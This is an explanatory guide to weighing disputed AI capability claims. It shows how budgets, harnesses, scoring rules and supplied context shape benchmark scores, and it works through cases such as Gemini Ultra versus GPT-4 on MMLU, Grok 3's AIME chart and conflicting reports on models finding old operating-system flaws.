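# How to judge disputed claims about what an AI model can do when speed, quality, context and cost point different ways

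## What a capability score depends on

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do a kind of task at a stated level, for example that it matches an expert at finding software flaws or can close a company's books at the end of the month. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments have to decide whether to believe them. The evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Two people can correctly cite very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, most often because they ran the model under different conditions or marked its answers by different rules.

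### Tasks, tokens, budgets and harnesses

The accounting benchmark *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), for example, tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies, each with its own ledgers, spreadsheets and invoices. Accountants wrote the tasks and listed the criteria a correct answer to each must meet, about 14 per task on average. Another AI model marked the answers against these criteria. On a sample of 1,687 criteria, its verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts 97.1% of the time. Each of the nine models attempted every task eight times because a model's output varies between runs.

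Language models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Developers charge for each token in the text a model reads, the reasoning it writes out and the answer it gives. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training, and is usually measured in tokens. Evaluators normally cap it with a budget, which limits the tokens, money or time a model may use on one task.

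The choice of unit already matters. Benchek and colleagues set budgets in dollars and converted them into tokens, assuming that nine tokens in ten are input (text the model reads) and one in ten is output. If a million input tokens cost p dollars and a million output tokens cost c dollars, a budget of B dollars buys

tokens = 1,000,000 × B / (0.9p + 0.1c).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 and $4.25. At nine input tokens for every output token, one dollar bought about 71,000 tokens from Claude Fable 5 and about 645,000 from Muse Spark 1.1. A test that gives each model a dollar therefore lets Muse Spark 1.1 use about nine times as many tokens. If the test instead gives both models the same number of tokens, the scores don't reflect the difference in price.

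A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates time horizons, meaning how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The score also depends on how the model uses those tokens. One long attempt leaves room to notice and fix mistakes, while several short attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

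A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and lets it retry, which some authors call a scaffold. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the independent benchmarking group Epoch AI, reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Sometimes the harness mainly affects cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses each and found pass rates within 8 percentage points of one another, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Sometimes the harness has little effect. When Benchek and colleagues moved eight models to a harness built for accounting work, the average score rose by 1.2 points, and only one model improved by more than chance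 would explain. There is no standard correction, so a reader has to find out which harness each side used.

A score also depends on smaller settings, such as the adjustable reasoning effort in many models, which controls how much they reason before answering. The machine on which an agent runs its programs can also affect the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic found a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Getting better results from extra test-time compute is called *test-time scaling*. A survey of it, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), treats a reported score as a product of the full procedure, including the budget, search method and stopping rule.

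### First attempt, best attempt, majority answer

A capability score depends on the rule used to turn completed runs into a number. The simplest score, written @1 or pass@1, is the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. With pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. With cons@64 ("cons" is short for consensus), the model answers 64 times and only its most common answer counts.

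For a single task that a model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Evaluators who want to measure reliability use the opposite rule, pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is p^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent (a model that works in steps with tools) that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

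In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random draw of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct answers in ten attempts, pass@5 is already 92%.

Putting a benchmark average into the first formula can give a badly wrong result. Claude Fable 5 fully solved 9.5% of the accounting tasks per attempt. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@8 would have been about 55%. The measured figure was 20.1%, because the model fails some tasks nearly every time and extra attempts help little on those.

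Unlike pass@1 and pass@k, a majority-vote score depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. The right answer will win a vote among 64 samples almost every time if the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each, but only about one time in twenty if they all fall on the same wrong answer. Pass@1 is 40% in both cases, and pass@64 is practically 100%. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small models, uses the gap between pass@k and the majority vote to measure how often a model produces a right answer that the vote fails to pick.

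Whether pass@k is a fair rule depends on who can recognise a correct answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that pass@k requires someone or something to check each attempt, while a majority vote does not. A programmer with good automatic tests can easily discard 63 bad attempts, but a patient given 64 diagnoses can't tell which ones are wrong. Under either rule, 64 attempts also cost about 64 times as much as one, so a chart that sets one model's cons@64 beside another's @1 compares different budgets as well as different models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, says that the choice of rule "affects what is being measured".

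Claude Fable 5's accounting results show how much a score can vary with the scoring rule. The model met 56.4% of the marking criteria and fully solved an average of 9.5% of tasks per attempt. Over eight attempts, it solved 20.1% of tasks at least once and 1.9% all eight times. Someone could quote the same runs to praise the model or to dismiss it.

### The dimensions that disputes turn on

Arguments about capability mostly concern six dimensions: quality, reliability, speed, cost, the context supplied and the breadth of tasks. The table compares the two leading models in Benchek and colleagues' study on each. The cost figures come from a separate experiment with a $50 cap per task.

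| Dimension | Measured as | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Marking criteria met | 56.4% | 52.6% |
| Reliability | Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Speed | Average minutes per attempt | 22.0 | 80.9 |
| Cost | Average spending per attempt | $32.36 | $5.25 |
| Context supplied | Files and tools available | Same | Same |
| Breadth | Task categories led, out of four | 3 | 1 |

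A firm with a deadline would probably choose the first model, while a firm with ten thousand routine reconciliations would probably choose the second. Neither model is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

Context supplied means everything the model receives besides the question: documents, instructions, hints, and feedback on its attempts. The models in the accounting test had to find the relevant files themselves, 7.5 per task on average, and the test would be easier if they were given the right files. Feedback can have an even larger effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not.

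Breadth is the easiest dimension to overstate in a headline. The accounting benchmark's four categories all cover bookkeeping around the monthly close, and its designers left out tax, audit and any task that requires asking the client a question. A high score would be much better evidence that a model can do month-end bookkeeping than that it can do an accountant's job.

### Two models, three true statements

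A difference in budget alone can produce a dispute. Suppose an evaluator gives two hypothetical models, A and B, the same tasks in the same harness, with one attempt at each task, and varies only the budget.

| Budget per task | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% |
| $10 | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 62% | 85% |

Model A is better at a budget of $1, the two models are equal at $10, and model B is better at $100. These claims contradict one another only when the budget is left out. Averaging the scores doesn't settle which model is better, because the result depends on which budgets are included. B leads by one point across all three budgets, 58.3% to 57.3%, but A leads by ten points if the $100 budget is excluded.

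This pattern occurs in real tests. With a budget of $1 per task, Benchek and colleagues measured 47.2% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 11.8% for Claude Fable 5, which used up its 71,000 tokens so quickly that it scored zero on more than a third of the tasks. At $50, Claude Fable 5 led by less than four points, with 55.2%. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) found that the top-ranked model changed with the token budget on all three benchmarks they tested, though they used small, older models and not all the changes were statistically significant. Some changes happened because a model ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. An unfinished answer should count as a failure if the claim is about work within a budget, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do with a larger one.

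An obvious response is to ask for fuller reporting. If readers could see the whole table, A's developer could no longer present the $1 row as the complete result. Fuller reporting could take the form of a score curve, a Pareto frontier or a cost-adjusted metric. A score curve gives a model's score at every budget instead of a single score. A Pareto frontier leaves out only the options that another option matches or beats on every dimension and beats on at least one. A cost-adjusted metric combines performance and cost in one number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which found that papers on well-known agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models in "essentially no form".

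But each added dimension also gives people another chance to pick a flattering result. Three budgets, three scoring rules and two harnesses make 18 possible comparisons between A and B. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one favoured A at the usual 5% significance level. Comparisons on the same tasks aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, though still above the 2.5% for a single comparison fixed in advance.

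Older fields have met this problem. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reran one benchmark study with all combinations of a range of reasonable choices, such as which data sets and performance measures to use. They showed how much the results vary and how much room that leaves for selective reporting. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of data sets for classifying measurements over time, gives a blunter example. It changes a standard method to discard the first quarter of every series, then reports accurate results for only the twenty data sets on which this pointless change happened to help.

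Reporting more dimensions can make capability claims harder to game, or it can give each side more results to choose from. Much depends on who picks the headline measurement, and when. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones whatever the results. That would stop A's developer from searching 18 comparisons for one that A wins, but a developer who already knows that A does well on small budgets could still name $1 as the primary budget before the experiment.

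## Writing a claim out in full

The claims about models A and B left out only the budget, but most disputed capability claims leave out more. Written out in full, a claim has eight slots:

> [Model version and harness], given [help], achieves [success rate] on [task set], judged by [success standard], within [budget] and [time allowed], compared with [a person or model, tested under stated conditions].

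The success standard is what counts as a correct result. The success rate is how often the model meets that standard, reported with the rule for counting attempts. Budget and time should be stated separately because a firm can pay for many attempts at once without waiting longer. Help is the context supplied, including any worked examples. The task set should be named exactly because two sides that both say "finding software flaws" may have set different tasks, as happened in the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

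### Two readings of "GPT-4 level"

For a long time after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, "GPT-4 level" was common praise for a new model. Suppose someone claims that Gemini Pro, the middle of three sizes in Google's first Gemini family, reached GPT-4 level at writing Python programs. Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), contains evidence for and against this claim.

| Slot | Reader who answers yes | Reader who answers no |
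|---|---|---|
| Task set | HumanEval, a public set of problems | Natural2Code, a new set kept off the web |
| Success standard | Correct program | Correct program |
| Success rate | 67.7% | 69.6% |
| Budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Help supplied | No worked examples | No worked examples |
| Model version and harness | Version with extra training for developers; harness not stated | Gemini Pro, no extra training mentioned; harness not stated |
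| Compared with | GPT-4 as OpenAI reported it in March 2023: 67.0% | GPT-4 as Google ran it in November 2023: 73.9% |

Both readers are right. They agree about the kind of task and the standard, but they differ in three rows: the problems, the version of Gemini Pro and the version of GPT-4. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The reader who says yes is also relying on a narrow lead, since HumanEval has 164 problems and 0.7 points is about one problem. A third reader who took "GPT-4 level" to mean general knowledge could cite MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gemini Pro scored 71.8% and GPT-4 86.4% when both saw five solved examples first.

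Even when everyone names the same rival, the comparison slot also needs a date, because a name like GPT-4 covers several models and a rival's reported score can change within a day. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* compares Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version than the original GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo did better on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had scores, but the article still found Claude 3 slightly better in everyday use, so the benchmarks didn't settle which model was better. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on one test. Three hours later the figure was 78%, and the next day it was 83%.

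The version slot matters just as much for the model the claim is about. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model and that the problem set had changed between the two tests, so both figures could be correct.

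Developers sometimes specify the harness themselves. For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI (2025) reported 39% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with an open-source harness, 48.9% in its main chart and 61% with its own internal tools. It also disclosed that it used only the 477 tasks it had validated on its own machines. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a wider gap on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% in OpenAI's, so the claim "Astra solves ARC-AGI-3" is true with OpenAI's harness but not with ARC Prize's.

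A reader who can't fill a slot should write "not stated" rather than guess. Missing information limits what anyone can conclude from a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. For instance, readers can't tell from the table above what either model's Python programs cost to produce.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 and 89.8% for human experts. Google warned in a footnote that evaluations of the earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

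OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 86.4%, with the model shown five solved examples before each question. Gemini Ultra instead answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, Google used the answer the model gave without any reasoning. Google chose the threshold for "enough" on a separate set of questions.

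*Gemini* also contains scores for both models under matched rules:

| Rule | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Immediate answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Most common of 32, or the immediate answer if too few agree | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

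GPT-4 led under three of the four rules. Gemini Ultra led only under the rule Google used for its headline, and by 2.7 points rather than the 3.6 implied by the headline figures. The claim that Gemini Ultra beat human experts also depends on that rule, since its next-best score was almost five points below theirs. The news site The Decoder noticed the problem at the time and remarked that Google hadn't put the five-example result "on the big stage".

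Testing two models under the same rules doesn't guarantee that both got the same effort. Google's rule raised Gemini Ultra's score by five points over a plain vote and made no difference to GPT-4's, which may only mean that Google had been looking for a rule that suited Gemini. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, then looked for one that suited GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, designing the prompts and running the tests on benchmarks Google had chosen took "just a couple of days". With the new prompts, Microsoft reported the highest MMLU score anyone had achieved, which put GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again.

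Google's number was accurate. With every slot filled, the claim would be that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 by 2.7 points on MMLU when each model gave 32 reasoned answers and fell back on its immediate answer if too few agreed. That is still a selective metric, because GPT-4 came out ahead under the other three rules. A developer can choose the best row when filling in the template, but readers can see which row it chose and so what else to ask for.

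### Grok 3 and o3-mini-high on AIME 2025

In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of results on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition with two papers of 15 questions each. The launch post, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% and named the condition: "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The chart also included OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, but only with its first-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

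| Model | First attempt | Most common of 64 answers (cons@64) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the chart |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing one model's 64 answers with another model's single answer. On first attempts, o3-mini-high led Grok 3 by 9.3 points, or roughly three questions, and Grok 3 mini by 4.6 points, or roughly one and a half questions.

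The missing score could well have changed the chart's message. Voting removed about half of Grok 3 mini's errors and about 70% of Grok 3's. Removing half of o3-mini-high's errors would have raised its score to about 93%, level with Grok 3, and removing 70% would have raised it to about 96%. These estimates are rough because voting helps less when a model keeps making the same mistake. Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini swap places between the two columns, so a lead on first attempts doesn't guarantee a lead after voting.

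Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", as quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. He had a point, since OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, has a chart with solid bars for first attempts and shading for the majority vote among 64 answers. OpenAI used the same style for o3-mini three weeks before Grok 3 came out. OpenAI once disclosed less than xAI did. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* notes that o3's published competitive programming rating, 2727, relied on a vote among an undisclosed number of answers.

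The reply is weaker as a defence of the ranking. OpenAI's two charts compared only its own models. According to Data Phoenix, the o3-mini chart was meant to show that the new model's first attempts beat the older o1 even when o1 had 64 answers. The extra answers therefore helped the older model, whereas in xAI's chart they helped the model xAI was promoting, and the rival had none.

The critics were also selective if they concluded from this exam that o3-mini-high was the better model in general. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on the previous year's AIME, on graduate-level science questions and on a programming benchmark. One reason to give the 2025 exam more weight is that it came out only a week before the launch, so the models had little chance to see its questions in training. But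 o3-mini-high's lead depends on the year of the exam, so "better at competition mathematics" is too broad a claim. Both models have since fallen well behind. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* ranks that model 126th of 240 overall, and the best score on a mock AIME is now 100%.

### Banning the contested word

In both disputes the two sides accepted nearly all the same numbers and still disagreed about which model was better. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for finding out whether anything remains to argue about in such a case. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south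 and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who disagree about whether he goes round it can agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel.

Chalmers's test, which he calls the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Ask the parties to find a sentence without it on which they still disagree, where that disagreement is part of the original one.
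3. If they find such a sentence, argue about that instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

If people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to dispute. An argument about whether someone is a murderer is different, because plenty would remain in dispute without the word "murderer", such as whether the accused used the knife.

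When the argument is over a definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions of it. "GPT-4 level 1" could mean solving at least as much of HumanEval as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023. "GPT-4 level 2" could mean solving at least as much of Natural2Code as GPT-4 did in November 2023. Both readers can then agree that Gemini Pro reached level 1 and missed level 2. They may still disagree about which result better predicts how the model will handle a program that nobody has published. That is a testable factual question, so their dispute was only partly verbal.

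Writing the claims out in full, without the word "better", also clarifies the Grok 3 dispute. Nobody disputes the 93.3% or the 86.6%. The only factual question left is what o3-mini-high would have scored with 64 answers. People also disagree about xAI's conduct, specifically whether its chart misled readers. In the Gemini Ultra case, the matched scores are all available, and the remaining question is mainly which rule suits the purpose.

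Sometimes the word itself matters, as Chalmers accepts. His examples include laws, contracts, and words such as "torture" that carry a judgement. If a contract promises a customer a system at "GPT-4 level", the parties can't agree to use the phrase in two ways, because a payment depends on which meaning holds. The phrase "human-expert performance" also matters to some extent in public debate, because people may treat a model differently once they hear it described that way.

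Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb. It can fail for words so basic that a language has no other way to express the disagreement, and he gives moral words like "good" as a possible case. Capability claims should seldom have this problem, since people can restate them as tasks, scores and conditions. A more practical danger is that someone calls a dispute merely verbal too early. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Ending the dispute suits whoever is ahead in the headlines, so anyone who calls it verbal needs to have looked for a remaining disagreement first.

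### Telling a fair objection from a selective one

Anyone can object to a capability claim by pointing to a dimension on which the model does worse. The objection may be accurate but selective, if the objector chose that dimension because it favours a conclusion and left out others that matter as much. Three tests help distinguish selective objections from fair ones.

**Did someone name the dimension before the result?** OpenAI had published GPT-4's five-example score nine months before Google announced Gemini Ultra, so critics who asked Google for a five-example score were holding it to a known standard. First-attempt scores were also in common use before Grok 3. An objector who names a dimension only after seeing the scores could have searched for a favourable one, just as a developer who didn't fix the terms in advance could have.

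An objector should apply the same standard to both sides. The demand for first-attempt scores meets this test because it gives a number for all three models in the Grok 3 dispute. In reply, Babuschkin held the objectors to the same standard. If consensus scores are misleading in xAI's charts, OpenAI's employees should say the same about the vote behind o3's programming rating. But showing that a critic is inconsistent doesn't make the criticised chart more informative. Readers who learn that both companies reported such scores should trust both charts less.

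**Does it matter to the decision at hand?** A student who asks a chatbot one question gets one answer, so the first attempt is the one that counts. A company that needs a few very reliable numerical answers might pay for 64 attempts at each and use the most common one. AIME suits this kind of voting because every answer is a whole number and a program can count matches, whereas 64 essays would rarely match. In *Gemini 1.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered when Google would build Gemini Ultra's 32-answer method into the product. Until it did, an ordinary user could learn little from the 90.0% score about the answers they would get. The score was more relevant to researchers who wanted to know how well the model could do with careful prompting.

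Failing the first of these tests seems to be a reason to examine a late objection more closely, not a reason to reject it. People often discover what a benchmark misses only when a model does surprisingly well or badly on it. Few readers would have thought to ask about the harness for ARC-AGI-3 before two harnesses gave scores 37 points apart. If late objections never counted, people would go on trusting a flawed benchmark just because nobody had foreseen the flaw.

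Google made a late objection of this kind in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 95.3%. Google argued that training on web material related to a benchmark can inflate a model's scores. In its experiment, a hundred more training steps on web extracts matching HellaSwag's training set raised Gemini Ultra to 96.0%, against 92.3% for GPT-4, when each model was shown one solved example. *Gemini* also reports the losing score, which counts in Google's favour. The experiment is good evidence that a little related text can change HellaSwag scores, which makes the benchmark less trustworthy. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had trained on such text, so it doesn't establish that Gemini Ultra was really ahead.

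A dispute from July 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI announced that an audit had found faults in 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark it had previously promoted. xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI on the benchmark. *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, accused OpenAI of a double standard in its headline. The timing is a good reason for suspicion, but whether the tasks are faulty doesn't depend on it, and other people can check by reading them.

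They can also rescore every model without the faulty tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, one model leads by 20, and 300 tasks turn out to be faulty. The leader may have gained its whole advantage on those 300, or it may be further ahead on the other 700. If the order changes, the objection mattered to the ranking, whatever the motive for raising it. If the order stays the same, the faults are still worth fixing, but they don't support ranking the trailing model higher. A sincere objector should also be willing to correct earlier claims that relied on the same tasks, including those made while their own model was ahead.

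## Checking that both sides tested the same task

In April 2026 three companies published results on whether AI models can find old flaws in operating systems. The results appear to conflict but are compatible, because the companies set their models different tasks. Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners, had found such flaws by itself. The security firm AISLE reported that eight small, cheap models had all spotted one of the same flaws. Ten days later another security firm, Semgrep, reported that five models, including three flagship models from large developers, did not reliably find that flaw.

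Each company also had something to sell. Anthropic sells the model. AISLE sells a flaw-finding system that can run on other developers' models, so it gains if the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it gains if a model alone isn't enough. These interests are a good reason to read the methods closely, but not to believe one side over another.

### What each company gave its models

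The argument centres on two flaws, one 17 years old in FreeBSD and one 27 years old in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a program it could read and run, with a short instruction to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate runs then each focused on a different file, and a final run checked the reports and dropped the trivial ones. For almost all the flaws, nobody helped the model after the first instruction.

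On OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer price because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested a much smaller part of the job. Fort sent eight models the single function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw, along with some notes. Each model had one request and no tools. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort graded the others from A- to F, giving the F to a model that called the code secure.

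Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test in which each of five models read the whole file containing each flaw eight times, and then only the faulty function eight times.

| | Anthropic | AISLE | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context supplied | Whole program, which the model could run | Faulty function only | Whole faulty file, or faulty function only |
| Hints | None beyond "find a flaw" | Notes on the function's inputs (FreeBSD) or on a behaviour to consider (OpenBSD) | None beyond "find the flaw" |
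| Runs | About 1,000 on OpenBSD; not stated for FreeBSD | One per model for each flaw | Eight per model for each flaw and setting |
| Cost | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD | Not stated | Not stated |
| False alarms | No rate given | Not measured on repaired code at first | Not measured on repaired code |
| Stage tested | Choosing code, spotting flaws, checking reports, building attacks | Spotting flaws, and reasoning about attacks | Spotting flaws |

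Semgrep tested the same models on the same flaws in both settings, so the results show how much the supplied context matters. Each cell in the next table gives the number of runs, out of 40, in which the model's main finding was in the right function. For OpenBSD, the model also had to name at least one of the flaw's three elements.

| | Whole file | Function only |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 | 34 |
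| OpenBSD | 1 | 32 |

The scoring rule creates part of the gap, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. A stricter rule for FreeBSD, which also required part of the explanation, lowers the function-only count from 34 to 24 but leaves the whole-file count at 2, so the effect of context is still large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but always after a different main finding. Semgrep didn't count those runs as successes, though a reviewer who read the whole report would have seen the right function.

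Semgrep objected that AISLE's hints had given the answer away. For FreeBSD this seems mostly wrong, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in all eight function-only runs without notes. The objection is much stronger for OpenBSD, where AISLE's hint pointed to one of the flaw's three elements. Without the hint, Semgrep's models missed that element in 36 of 40 function-only runs.

### Faulty code and repaired code

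All the results so far concern code that does contain a flaw. Soon after AISLE's post appeared, Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of the eight models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort called this a fair test and ran it on more models. Six of them read both versions three times each:

| | Flaw reported | No flaw reported |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version, 18 runs | 18 | 0 |
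| Repaired version, 18 runs | 12 | 6 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that a test flags, here 18 out of 18, or 100%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it clears, here 6 out of 18, or 33%. A program that always printed "flawed" would also have a sensitivity of 100%, so sensitivity means little without specificity. Three of the six models reported a flaw in all six of their runs. They had described a real flaw in the faulty version, so their hits weren't blind guesses, but a maintainer couldn't have used their verdicts to tell whether the repair had worked.

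Low specificity does most damage when flaws are rare. Suppose 100 functions out of 10,000 are faulty. A scanner with AISLE's measured rates would flag all 100, along with two thirds of the 9,900 sound ones:

real flaws / all reports = 100 / (100 + 6,600) ≈ 1.5%.

Someone would have to read about 67 reports to find each real flaw. The true number could be much lower, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the faulty one, and most sound code doesn't resemble faulty code that closely. Eighteen runs on one function are also weak evidence about other code. In an earlier exercise, Fort had given models a harmless snippet that looks flawed. GPT-OSS-20b correctly judged it harmless but failed on the repaired FreeBSD code every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b did the reverse.

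*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found high false-alarm rates when eight frontier models read source code, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Anthropic didn't publish a false-alarm rate for Mythos Preview's whole search. The nearest figure in Carlini and colleagues' post measures how well the model judged severity. Human reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

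### Splitting the job into stages

Fort divides security work into five stages: choosing which code to examine, spotting a flaw in it, checking the report, writing a repair and, for some purposes, building an exploit, meaning a working attack. A model can be good at one stage and poor at another. For the first three,

chance of a useful report = chance of examining the right code × chance of spotting the flaw there × chance that the report survives checking.

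AISLE's first test measured only the middle factor. Fort had already chosen the right code, which made the first factor 1, and the test had no step for checking the reports. Fort acknowledged this and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The post also says that AISLE didn't test models with tools, and that Mythos is almost certainly very capable. AISLE's complaint was that Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive the capability was.

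Fort also argued that handing over the function was reasonable, because any good search system narrows down the code before a model studies it closely. Anthropic's own system, for example, ranked files and assigned one to each run. On this view, the surrounding system, with its targeting, checking and built-in security expertise, matters more than the model. Cheap models even have an advantage, because a firm can afford to run them on every file instead of guessing where to look.

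The April test was weak in one respect, because the person who chose the function already knew where the flaw was. A system without that knowledge would have to show the model a lot of sound code, and the 12 false alarms in 18 runs would then matter as much as the 18 hits. Semgrep similarly argued that finding a known flaw again means little unless the tester also reports the number of false alarms.

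A third security company, Vidoc Security, tested whether a system could do the narrowing. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the models in Semgrep's test. Each model first divided the file into pieces (42 for FreeBSD), and a separate run then examined each piece. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, but GPT-5.4 missed it each time.

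Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc used different scoring and tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but the improvement is large and nobody pointed the model to the right function. This supports Fort's argument about systems, though GPT-5.4's failure in the same system suggests that the model matters too. Scanning a file cost less than $30, but Vidoc didn't report how many false alarms the other pieces produced.

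### Searching without a pointer

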